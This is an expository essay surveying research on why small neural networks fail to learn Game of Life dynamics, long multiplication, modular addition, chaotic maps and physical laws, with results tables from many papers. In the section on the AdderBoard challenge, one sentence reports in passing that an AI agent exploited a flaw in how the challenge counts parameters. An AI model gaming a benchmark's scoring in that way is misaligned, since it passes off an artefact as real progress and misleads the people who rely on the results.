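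Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. Each cell is alive (1) or dead (0) and has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. If N is the number of live neighbours and C is the cell's own state, the whole rule is

next state = 1 exactly when 5 ≤ 2N + C ≤ 7.

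A live cell gives 5 with two live neighbours and 7 with three. A dead cell gives 4 with two live neighbours, 6 with three and 8 with four.

A rule that depends only on C and N has 2 × 9 = 18 cases, so 18 bits are enough to pick out Life from the 262,144 rules of this kind. An arbitrary rule for a 3×3 block of cells has 512 cases and needs 512 bits.

The output goes up and then down as s = 2N + C increases. A single unit cannot do this if its activation function is monotone, which means it never falls as its input rises. Two ReLU units can do it together, because ReLU(s − 4) − 4 × ReLU(s − 7) is positive only when s is 5, 6 or 7. Training has to coordinate the two units, because the second must switch on at the right point and cancel the first strongly enough. A single quadratic unit is enough, because 2 − (s − 6)² is also positive only when s is 5, 6 or 7.

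### Small networks rarely find the rule

In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position on the grid. Their smallest network has 25 parameters, with two 3×3 filters, one unit that combines them and one output unit. They worked out by hand parameter values that compute one step of Life perfectly. Then they trained 64 copies from random starting weights, each on a million random boards, and only three learned the rule. With three times as many units in each hidden layer, or 85 parameters, more than half of the copies succeeded.

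Success depended heavily on the starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took one set of starting weights from which a network had learned the rule, and trained again from altered copies. Reversing the sign of one randomly chosen weight made about 20% of the runs fail, and reversing four to six made more than half fail. When they instead reversed the sign of one weight after a network had learned the rule, about 90% of the networks did not recover with further training.

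Success also depended on how many cells started alive on the training boards. The minimal network succeeded in 14% of runs when 35% of cells started alive, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best starting density is about 38%, where the share of cells alive after one step is highest, at roughly 37%. On much emptier or fuller boards, nearly every cell dies, which pushes the network towards predicting death everywhere. The narrow peak is uncertain, because a later test of ReLU networks of twice the minimal width, with 16 runs at each density, gave the best results at both 40% and 60%.

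### Lottery tickets and large networks

Springer and Kenyon interpret their results using the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network trains well because it contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to be well suited to training. A wider network contains more subnetworks, so it would be more likely to include one like this.

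A rough calculation is compatible with this. The triple-width network has six filters and three combining units, so it contains 45 overlapping copies of the minimal network. If each copy had an independent 3-in-64 chance of success, at least one would succeed in almost 90% of runs. If only three separate copies counted, the figure would be 13%. The measured rate, somewhat over half, lies between the two. This evidence is indirect, though, because extra units could also help by giving gradient descent more ways around a bad region.

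Much larger networks learn far longer rules. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, Gilpin (2018) trained 2,560 networks on random rules for 3×3 blocks, most of them unlike Life, and every network learned its rule. Each had 12 hidden layers of 100 units, or about 112,000 weights for a table of 512 entries. In narrower networks, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly when the network learned another part of the rule, and some runs never learned all of it. Gilpin compares this to a random search.

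Gilpin started from the rule that sends every block to 0 and switched randomly chosen entries to 1, one at a time. Even in the large networks, rules with closer to equal numbers of zeros and ones trained more slowly and ended with a higher loss. In this sample, those rules also have longer descriptions, since a table with ten randomly placed ones takes about 68 bits to describe and one with 256 takes about 507. But a table with 256 ones can also have a short description. A very short program computes the parity of all nine cells, for example, though random sampling would almost never produce that table.

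### Changing the activation function

In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept the minimal layout and replaced the ReLU activation. Their most reliable replacement was a quadratic whose coefficients the network learns along with its weights.

| Activation | Shape | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable quadratic | can rise and fall | 128 of 128 |
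| PReLU | ReLU with a learnable slope for negative inputs | 124 of 128 |
| Square, x² | falls, then rises | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU | dips slightly, then rises | 15 of 16 |
| Absolute value | falls, then rises | 8 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU | monotone, with a fixed slope for negative inputs | 4 of 16 |
| CELU | monotone | 1 of 16 |
| Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU | monotone | 0 of 16 each |

ReLU's zero successes in 16 runs are consistent with the earlier result of three in 64, because at that rate 16 runs would all fail nearly half the time. The quadratic network has 34 adjustable numbers to the ReLU network's 25, but the extra numbers do not explain its success. When Ahmed and Davis froze the weights that combine the filters, leaving 29 numbers to train, it still succeeded in all 128 runs. When they froze the quadratic's coefficients instead, leaving 25, it succeeded in 78% of runs.

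A non-monotonic activation suits the rule but is not essential. PReLU with its negative-side slope fixed at 0.25 is monotonic, and it succeeded in 59% of runs. This is likely because the slope lets some gradient through when a unit's input is negative. A ReLU unit passes back no gradient there, so one that is off for every example cannot recover.

Tanh did much better in a different set-up. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) trained a similar network with 23 adjustable numbers, using tanh after the filters and ReLU after the combining unit. With Adam and random boards at 38% density, it learned one step in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for a version that used ReLU in both places. Subtracting one tanh curve from another makes a bump, so a pair of monotone units can suit Life well. They tuned the step size for each optimizer, which may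 account for part of the difference from the zero in the table.

Replacing numerical units with logic gates also works. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a network that learns which logical operation each gate should perform. It learned Life perfectly, with 336 of a possible 3,199 gates active.

One-step Life is therefore hard to learn for networks that have both minimal width and an unsuitable activation, and changing either one removes most of the difficulty. The rule's description length is 18 bits in all of these experiments, so it cannot explain why some networks learn the rule and others fail.

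### Predicting several steps ahead

Predicting several steps at once is harder. A cell's state two steps ahead depends on a 5×5 block, which has about 33.5 million possible patterns. A program only has to apply the same rule twice, but a network trained on only the first and last boards has to learn the step in between.

None of Springer and Kenyon's minimal networks learned to predict two or more steps ahead. For two steps, a network needed about four times the minimal width to succeed in over half of the runs. For three or more, even 24 times the minimal width was not enough. At large widths, four steps proved easier than three, which Springer and Kenyon suggest may be due to noise or quirks of the data.

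Bibin and Dereventsov improved the learning of two steps of Life by designing the training data. They drew a 32×32 pattern containing the most informative local arrangements and reflected it to make a symmetric 64×64 board, since the rule treats all neighbours alike. Training on this one board with Adam raised the success rate of tanh networks from 15% to 68%. When the network used the same weights for both steps, as a program would reuse the same code, the success rate was 44% with random boards and 81% with the designed one. The gain on one-step Life was small, and no minimal network learned three or more steps with either kind of data.

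Transformers show a similar drop. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained them on one-dimensional automata in which each cell depends on five cells of the previous row. Given ten rows produced by a rule absent from its training data, a transformer correctly predicted 96% of the cells in the next row, but only 80% in the row after that and under 75% in later rows. Giving the transformer the rule made its predictions for the next two rows nearly perfect, but its accuracy on the third and fourth was still only about 75%.

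Part of the difficulty was that predicting further ahead took more layers. When Burtsev trained the transformer to predict four future rows at once, it needed 2 layers to get the first row right, at least 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth. All the models did better when they generated one row at a time and took it as input for the next, just as chain of thought helps on parity.

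*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) separated this effect from what a network has learned. Guo and Liu trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data by removing the noise in stages, to continue a run of Life for eight frames. When the model worked on all eight frames together, it got every cell right in 42.2% of runs. With the same weights, finishing each frame before starting the next raised this to 99.9%. For a model trained on billiard balls, the order hardly mattered (99.2% against 100%), because a ball's later position follows directly from its current position and velocity. Life has no such shortcut, so the model has to work out each intermediate board.

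### Transformers have to learn which cells matter

A convolutional filter takes in only a cell and its neighbours, but a transformer that reads the grid as one long sequence has to learn which cells are neighbours, so how it represents position matters. Guo and Liu tested this on an 8×8 grid whose opposite edges join. A transformer that learned a separate code for each position ran Life for eight steps without an error in every test. One that used a scheme common in language models, which represents only distance along the sequence, did so in 39.1% of runs, and 95% of the errors were on the border. Representing rows and columns separately restored perfect performance without adding any weights.

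Once the network has to find the relevant cells, rules of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained the same transformer on three elementary automata, in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two nearest neighbours, so every rule is a table of eight bits. The transformer learned Rule 110 quickly. It learned Rule 90, the parity of the two neighbours, more slowly, and it rarely learned Rule 150, the parity of all three cells, well enough to predict new rows.

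So and colleagues attribute the difference to what a learner can predict before it knows the full rule. Rule 110 outputs 1 in five of its eight cases, so a constant guess already removes 0.046 bits of uncertainty per cell, and knowing one input cell raises this to 0.094. Knowing any single cell does not help with Rule 90, and even knowing two does not help with Rule 150, so for Rule 150 the transformer has to find the right three of the 20 cells in the row without any partial signal. In Life, 73% of cells are dead one step after a board starts half alive, so a constant guess removes about 0.15 bits per cell. Life is therefore much more like Rule 110 than like the parity rules 90 and 150, which helps explain why it is easy for large networks.

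They also changed the training data to give Rule 90 some early signal. When 13 to 15 of the 20 starting cells were ones, single cells became informative. With large training sets, the transformer learned the rule in far fewer steps, as measured on ordinary random rows. With ordinary random training data, Rule 90 took more steps to learn from larger training sets, because small random samples contain accidental imbalances that help training get started, and these fade as the sample grows.

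### Working out an unfamiliar rule

In the Life experiments, a network learns one fixed rule. Predicting how an unfamiliar automaton will continue from its earlier frames is harder. Berkovich and Buehler (2024) built *LifeGPT*, a transformer that predicts Life, and Berkovich, David and Buehler (2025) turned to inferring the rules of two-dimensional automata in *AutomataGPT*. Guo and Liu tested an adapted version of LifeGPT and several other networks on 18-bit rules absent from their training data. Each network had to predict eight frames from the previous eight.

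A short program can solve this task by recording what followed each combination of C and N, then looking up the answer. The standard convolutional network ran Life perfectly but continued only 18.9% of the unfamiliar automata without an error. The adapted LifeGPT continued 64.2% without an error. It predicted 99.8% of individual cells correctly, but with 512 cells to predict, many runs still contained at least one error.

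The networks' input contained all the information they needed, but they did not reliably learn to connect each cell's neighbourhood with the cell's state one frame later. Guo and Liu supplied that connection by attaching to each cell its neighbourhood in the previous frame. This added 704 weights to a small transformer and raised its success rate from 25.8% to 99.9%. A specialized network that had the pairing built in made no errors with only 2,600 weights, while a standard transformer with 6.6 million weights succeeded in 52.7% of runs.

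## Why do networks fail to extrapolate simple arithmetic?

Training can cover all 512 cases of the Game of Life's update rule, but it can't cover every case of arithmetic, because numbers can be arbitrarily large. A short program for squaring or long multiplication works on numbers of any size, but a network trained on small numbers often fails on larger ones.

### Straight lines beyond the data

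A ReLU unit's output is a straight line with one kink. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually passes the last kink, and from there the network's output is a straight line too. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. In the paper's experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the output became very close to linear (R² above 0.99) almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

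If a network fits x² for inputs between −1 and 1 and continues along the tangent outside that range, it outputs 19 at x = 10 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. The networks extrapolated linear functions if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a linear function with 1,000 random weights, which takes thousands of bits to describe, but not x², which a program a few characters long can compute.

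Networks with other activation functions can also fail to extrapolate. A two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. The theorem does not automatically cover common smooth activations. A single GELU unit levels off on one side and grows on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a GELU network diverged on both sides.

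### Units built for arithmetic

In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), Trask and colleagues found that several standard architectures could do simple arithmetic within the training range but that none could do it outside. They designed a unit with two paths. The first computes

a = Ŵx, where Ŵ = tanh(W) × σ(M), entry by entry.

W and M are learned, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This formula pushes each entry of Ŵ towards −1, 0 or 1, so the path adds and subtracts inputs without rescaling them. The second path computes

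m = exp(Ŵ log(|x| + ε)),

which multiplies and divides, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. A learned gate chooses between the paths. With both weights equal to 1 and a tiny ε, the inputs 3 and 5 give 8 on the first path and 15 on the second, and the same weights work for inputs of any size.

The absolute value discards signs, so −3 times 5 comes out as 15. *Neural Power Units* (2020) fixes this with complex numbers, while *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) redesigns the addition and multiplication units so that they train more stably. In all these designs, people supply the operation, and training only has to select the inputs. Xu and colleagues similarly concluded that extrapolation in general works when the architecture or the input features already contain the task's nonlinear steps.

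### Which digits of a product are hard

Language models read and write numbers as strings of digits, so for them multiplication is a procedure with many steps. Number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. The products that contribute to position k add up to

s_k = sum of a_i b_j over all i + j = k.

Adding the carry r_{k−1} from the previous position gives the running sum ĉ_k, which determines both the digit c_k of the answer and the next carry:

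ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}, c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋, with r_{−1} = 0.

For 12 × 34, s₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. Then s₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Finally, s₂ = 1 × 3 = 3, and the carry makes it 4, so the answer is 408. A program needs only a short loop to do this.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing every number with the ones digit first. The training set had 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of the 81 million possible pairs. A two-layer transformer trained only on questions and answers got under 1% of products completely right, and a 12-layer transformer did no better. The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when the training examples initially included a chain of thought, which the researchers shortened by eight tokens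 with each pass through the data until it was gone.

The two-layer network trained on answers alone got only about 1% of its training examples right, so it failed even when it didn't have to extrapolate. It quickly learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, later learned c₂, and never learned c₃ to c₆. The digit c₀ depends on one product of digits and c₁ on three, while c₃ depends on ten and c₆ on all 16. The top digit c₇ also depends on all 16, but the leading digits of the two factors largely determine it.

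Once the network had learned the easy digits, nearly all the remaining gradient came from the middle ones, but their loss stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled in a local optimum where the network doesn't connect the middle digits to all the input digits they depend on. Changing an input digit often had too little effect on the middle digits of the output, and the researchers could not accurately read the running sum from the network's internal signals. In the successful network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the sequence, and the second layer collected the results required for each output digit.

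To fix this, they added a second term to the loss, the squared error of a linear readout that had to predict ĉ_k from two attention heads at each output digit. The two-layer network then reached 99% without any chain-of-thought training data. It learned the digits from the outside in, with c₅ last. Someone who already knew the procedure had to choose the extra label, as with the intermediate products that make parity learnable.

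Training on answers alone does not always fail this badly. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95%.

### A cellular automaton that multiplies

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the dependence on distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a row. Wei instead places two n-bit numbers on a grid of 2n by n cells, with the product a_i b_j in row i and column j, so that every update involves only neighbouring cells. At each step, values slide diagonally towards the first column, where all products with i + j = k end up in row k. Each cell in that column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row.

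Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies one learned rule to every cell repeatedly, and rounded its output to whole numbers after each step. The network had 321 parameters and trained on multiplying numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly at all lengths tried, up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits) per factor. One product of that size takes 4,106 steps on a grid of 33.6 million cells. All ten random starts succeeded with 321 parameters, but only three succeeded with 81.

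Wei trained five other architectures in the same way on the same grid: three transformers, the sequence model Mamba, and a small multilayer perceptron. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeatedly apply their learned rule to larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, whose weights always add up to 1 and therefore change when the grid grows. The perceptron's result is doubtful because the perceptron processes each cell without information about its neighbours, so it cannot represent the rule. Its perfect single-step score suggests a problem with how Wei measured accuracy.

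Wei concludes that multiplication was never as hard as people believed. But much of the solution was in place before training began:

- The grid already contains every product a_i b_j, so the network never multiplies anything. It only has to move numbers and add them with carries, and the layout brings the right numbers together.
- Each cell's value v comes with a second input, cos(πv), which is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. This gives the network the remainder after division by 2, which it would otherwise have to learn.
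- The training labels come from the true rule, applied to random intermediate states. The program that generates them already contains the whole algorithm.

A fair count of description length would include all of this as well as the 321 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters alone take about 10,000 bits, which is longer than a program of a few lines for long multiplication. Wei's narrower claim holds, since a different layout removes the dependence on distant digits. The experiment also shows that gradient descent can learn a local rule accurately enough to repeat it thousands of times, though not that it could have found the layout or the steps.

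### Addition with a handful of parameters

Addition lets us directly compare what a network can represent with what training finds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge, AdderBoard, to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. In one copy of its leaderboard, the smallest network with hand-set weights has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one has 62. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a network with 57. In October 2026, *Infinity Machine* (2026) described an AI agent that designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes.

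These counts leave out part of a network's description length. For example, the rules don't count fixed position codes, which help a network line up the digits. In its next session, the AI agent exploited a flaw in how the challenge counts parameters.

The choice of training examples mattered a lot. A carry passes through a column only when its two digits add up to 9, about one time in ten, so a carry passes through nine columns in a row in roughly one in a billion random sums. In Zarechnev's experiments with slightly larger networks, about one random start in ten succeeded at first. When 80% of the early examples had long carries, and that share then fell on a fixed schedule, all three starts succeeded. The share of completely correct sums typically jumped from zero to over 90% within a few thousand steps.

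### Modular addition and grokking

These late jumps are further cases of grokking. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Power and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with small transformers trained on tasks such as modular division. Addition modulo 97 is now a standard example. It adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and takes the remainder after division by 97, so its full table has 9,409 entries. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 1,882 of them and notes that the delay disappears when the training set covers more of the table.

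Storing the answers to 1,882 addition problems modulo 97 takes about 12,400 bits, at 6.6 bits each. The rule (a+b)%97 is eight characters, or 64 bits, so it is shorter than the list of answers once there are about ten examples. A network trained by gradient descent nevertheless memorizes the examples first and learns the rule much later. Zhao measures this delay as a ratio, so a network that fits its training set at step 1,000 and generalizes at step 50,000 has a delay of 50.

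The solution it eventually finds does not look like the program. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past 96 returns to the start. It can do this with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is a whole multiple of 2π/97. Researchers have watched this mechanism form before accuracy on new examples rises, so the sudden jump hides gradual progress. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analyses two-layer networks and attributes the delay to a late change of regime. At first the network behaves like the simplified model behind spectral bias, in which the weights barely move, and this is enough to memorize the examples. It generalizes only after its internal features change.

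The change also makes the network more compressible. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, removed as much detail from a network's weights as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. In networks trained without regularization such as weight decay, the compressed size stayed large and the networks never generalized.

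Grokking is therefore some of the best evidence that training with a penalty on weights can move from a long description to a short one. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 of its networks trained on modular multiplication generalized late. For multiplication modulo 97, its measure of weight size fell from about 9,600 during memorization to under 400 afterwards. The drop is in the direction that Musat's theorem on weight size and program length would suggest. But DeMoss and colleagues warn that small weights can still hold a lot of detail, so weight decay alone does not guarantee a short description.

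Modular addition also avoids the hardest part of extrapolation. The addition table is finite, and the network sees nearly every number during training, though not every pair. A network that has learned addition modulo 97 cannot handle the number 98.

### Longer numbers than in training

Length generalization means handling inputs longer than any in the training data. In these longer inputs, digits appear in positions that never occurred in training, and attention has to spread over more digits. Wei's survey describes methods that have the model write out intermediate steps, or that give it information about which digits belong together. These methods typically extended the length a model could handle by a factor of two or three.

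A network can answer correctly at every tested length and still fail at a longer one. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) proves that no finite set of tests can rule this out when each step can read all earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. The proof builds a network with one attention head whose unwanted influence grows with the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, the head can be set so that its influence is too weak to change any answer on those tests but strong enough to change one on a longer input.

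A finite test can show that a model does arithmetic correctly at any length if each step reads only a small part of an external memory. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to carry out written arithmetic while seeing three cells of a worksheet at a time. Only 2,446 different views can occur, and the model handled 12 of them correctly before this training and all of them afterward. It therefore adds, multiplies and divides numbers of any length without error, provided that the surrounding program, which Mohsenvand wrote by hand, is correct. That program lays out the problem and decides which cells the model sees next.

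### What current language models can do

Leading language models now do long arithmetic very well if they can write out their reasoning. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave several models 220 problems without tools:

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
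| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 120 of 120 |

Gemini and DeepSeek failed mostly because they reached the output limit. GPT and Claude finished every answer, and their wrong sums looked just like their correct ones.

Without written steps, the limit is much lower. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, made models answer immediately. After seeing ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right, but almost none of the problems that combined five to seven operations. A large transformer can therefore compute most four-digit products, which the small networks of Bai and colleagues could not. It is unclear how Qwen learned to do this, since its training data may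 include many worked calculations.

Answering immediately also causes errors in long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked an earlier generation of models for only the sum of two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Most of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three from the left, and these groups match the thousands, millions and so on only at those lengths.

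The carry errors looked independent of one another. If a model mishandles 1% of columns with a carry and a sum has 20 of them, it gets the whole sum right about 82% of the time. A program doesn't make these errors because it applies the same exact rule in every column.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit of a multiplication wrong, its answer was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Similar-sized Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern. Products with more carries were harder for the models.

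A model with tools can use a program to do the calculation. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

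## Are physical laws smooth enough for networks to find them?

Gradient descent might learn physical laws more easily than long multiplication. Physical laws mostly connect things that are close together, and their effects usually change gradually as the causes change, whereas a digit of a product can depend on many distant digits of the factors. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that the functions that arise in physics tend to belong to the small class that neural networks can represent with few parameters.

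### The argument from the structure of physics

Physicists often summarize a system by its Hamiltonian, a formula for its energy. In statistical physics, the Hamiltonian also determines how probable each state is, because lower-energy states are more likely. Lin and colleagues point out that most Hamiltonians in physics are polynomials of degree 2 to 4. Each variable also usually interacts directly only with its neighbours, and the same formula holds at every place and time.

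These properties greatly shorten the description. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments. A general Hamiltonian of degree 2 for these pressures has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, about 2,000 coefficients remain, and if the same rule also applies at all times, only 3 remain.

Networks can compute such polynomials because a few units are enough to multiply two numbers. Let σ be a smooth activation function whose second derivative at 0, σ₂, is not zero. For small u and v,

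uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ₂).

The constant and linear terms cancel, and the squares leave 4uv. Shrinking the inputs and enlarging the output to compensate makes the error as small as desired, so a network needs only slightly more than four units per multiplication. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n variables, but a deep network can multiply them two at a time.

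The argument is only about what networks can represent, and training may not find those representations. Parity is also a product, so the same construction represents it with about four units per input, but standard training rarely finds that solution.

The argument also depends on the choice of variables. Newtonian gravity is quadratic in the gravitational field, but in terms of the positions of two bodies, the energy contains 1/r, which is not a polynomial and grows without bound as the bodies approach each other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that discarding some of a simple system's variables, or observing only transformed versions of them, generally produces "a mess". A camera discards some variables and transforms others. The height of a falling ball is a quadratic function of time, but the brightness of any one pixel jumps when the ball enters it and again when the ball leaves. *DNNs,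 Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the functions that most need explaining are those that map pixels to objects such as dogs, and that a low polynomial degree does not distinguish these functions from others.

### Simple laws with complicated consequences

A simple law can have complicated consequences. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example from chaos theory, has degree 2. Applying it twice gives a polynomial of degree 4, and applying it n times gives one of degree 2ⁿ, which is about a million for n = 20. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the graph of one step has a single hump, and the graph of 20 steps has 524,288. But the program that computes n steps barely grows with n, because it only has to store the number of repetitions, which takes about log₂ n bits.

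Substituting x = sin²φ turns each step into a doubling of the angle, because 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ). After n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿφ), a single wave whose frequency doubles with every step. If a network trained by gradient descent receives φ as a point on a circle, and its training time grows with the square of the frequency, as in the two-layer ReLU networks that Basri and colleagues analysed, then each extra step quadruples the training time. Learning to predict 20 steps ahead would take about 275 billion times as long as learning to predict one.

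The 20-step function requires 20 multiplications, so a deep network built with the construction of Lin and colleagues needs only about 80 units to represent it. As with the Game of Life, the difficulty is learning the intermediate steps from examples that contain only the first and last values.

A network could instead learn the one-step rule and apply it repeatedly, but small errors roughly double at each step. After 20 steps, an error of one part in a million grows to about the size of the interval from 0 to 1. Long-range prediction of a chaotic system therefore requires both the starting value and the learned rule to be very precise.

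Simple laws can also have abrupt consequences. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy is a degree-2 polynomial that sums products of neighbouring atoms' values. On a very large square grid, the exact solution has no overall magnetization above a critical temperature. Only 1% below that temperature, the magnetization is 69% of its maximum.

Physical laws that involve contacts or thresholds have jumps. When a ball hits the floor, its velocity reverses within milliseconds. A block standing on shaking ground does not rock until the ground's acceleration passes a threshold that depends on the block's shape. A network that learns low frequencies first will round off such jumps for a long time during training.

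### Differential equations with rapidly varying solutions

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. The equation u″ = −k²u has the solution sin(kx). Raising k from 1 to 1,000 adds about ten bits to the law's description but makes the solution vary a thousand times as fast.

Physics-informed networks solve such equations by training on the residual, the amount by which the network's output violates the equation. Suppose the equation is u″ = g and the network's error contains a wave c sin(kx). Differentiating twice multiplies the wave's amplitude by k², so its contribution to the squared loss is multiplied by k⁴. In a wide network, this part of the error shrinks at a rate proportional to k⁴λ_k, where λ_k is the eigenvalue that sets the learning speed for ordinary fitting.

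The factor k⁴ explains why a loss with derivatives can reverse the usual learning order, but the reversal does not continue to arbitrarily high frequencies. A network for this equation needs a smooth activation such as tanh, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. For smooth activations, λ_k eventually falls faster than any power of k, so k⁴ can no longer compensate. If λ_k halved each time k rose by 1, the network would learn frequencies near 6 first, and frequency 30 would take about 27,000 times as long. Solutions that vary quickly enough therefore remain hard to learn unless the network changes, as with Dolean's windowed units.

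### Phases of matter that resist learning

*Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes data that networks fail to learn even though the process that generates the data is local and symmetric. Its main example is based on the toric code, a method of protecting quantum information from errors. The bits sit at the points of a square grid whose opposite edges join, and all start at 0. Each link between neighbouring points has an error with probability p, and each error flips the bits at both ends of the link. A network has to learn from samples of the bits to generate new samples with the same probabilities.

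A short program can do this by tossing one biased coin per link. Every error flips two bits, so the number of ones is always even.

On a 7×7 grid, a convolutional network could learn the distribution when p was below about 0.11. Above this value, it failed to learn that the number of ones is even, and about half of its samples broke the rule. By a standard measure, its distribution stayed at least one bit away from the true one, which is exactly the gap that missing this rule produces. Recurrent networks and transformers gave similar results.

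When p = ½, for example, any 48 of the 49 bits look like independent coin tosses, so the rule can be detected only from all 49 together. More generally, above the threshold the true distribution has a counterpart in which the number of ones is always odd, and on large grids any small group of bits looks almost the same under both. Kumar and colleagues proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can distinguish the two if each query involves only a limited number of bits. They can show that training acts like such an algorithm for some networks and conditions, and rely on experiments for the rest.

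This is a clear example of how hidden variables can make a distribution hard to learn. If the samples also recorded which links had errors, each bit would depend only on the four links that meet at its point, and a table of 16 cases would describe it. Without the links, the network has to find a parity over the whole grid. As with ordinary parity, special starting weights remove the difficulty. When Kumar and colleagues started a network from weights that already generated only even numbers of ones, it learned the distribution.

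*Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement* (2025) found a comparable limit for networks inferring the entanglement that measurements create in a quantum circuit. A transformer, an LSTM and a fully connected network all failed beyond essentially the same circuit depth, so the limit does not come from the biases of one architecture.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

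Planetary motion avoids most of these problems. The force varies smoothly unless a planet comes very close to its star. A lone planet repeats the same ellipse around its star, so small errors grow only in proportion to time instead of doubling at every step.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights, about the size of GPT-2, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of a star and up to ten planets, sampled at regular time intervals, and had to predict the next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

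To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network generalizes when it learns something new from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine everything else about its motion. A network that relies on this state should readily learn other quantities that depend on it.

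Vafa and colleagues made up 100 such quantities, each a random linear function of the state. For each one, they trained a separate copy of the network a little further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other orbits. There is no single correct answer here, since many functions fit 100 examples. The probe therefore measures which inputs the copies treat alike. If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x after training on data set D, the measure for two inputs is

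I(x₁, x₂) = −average over D of (m_D(x₁) − m_D(x₂))².

A value near zero means the copies almost always give the two inputs the same answer. The researchers compared these values with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. The network did not match the oracle, and it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

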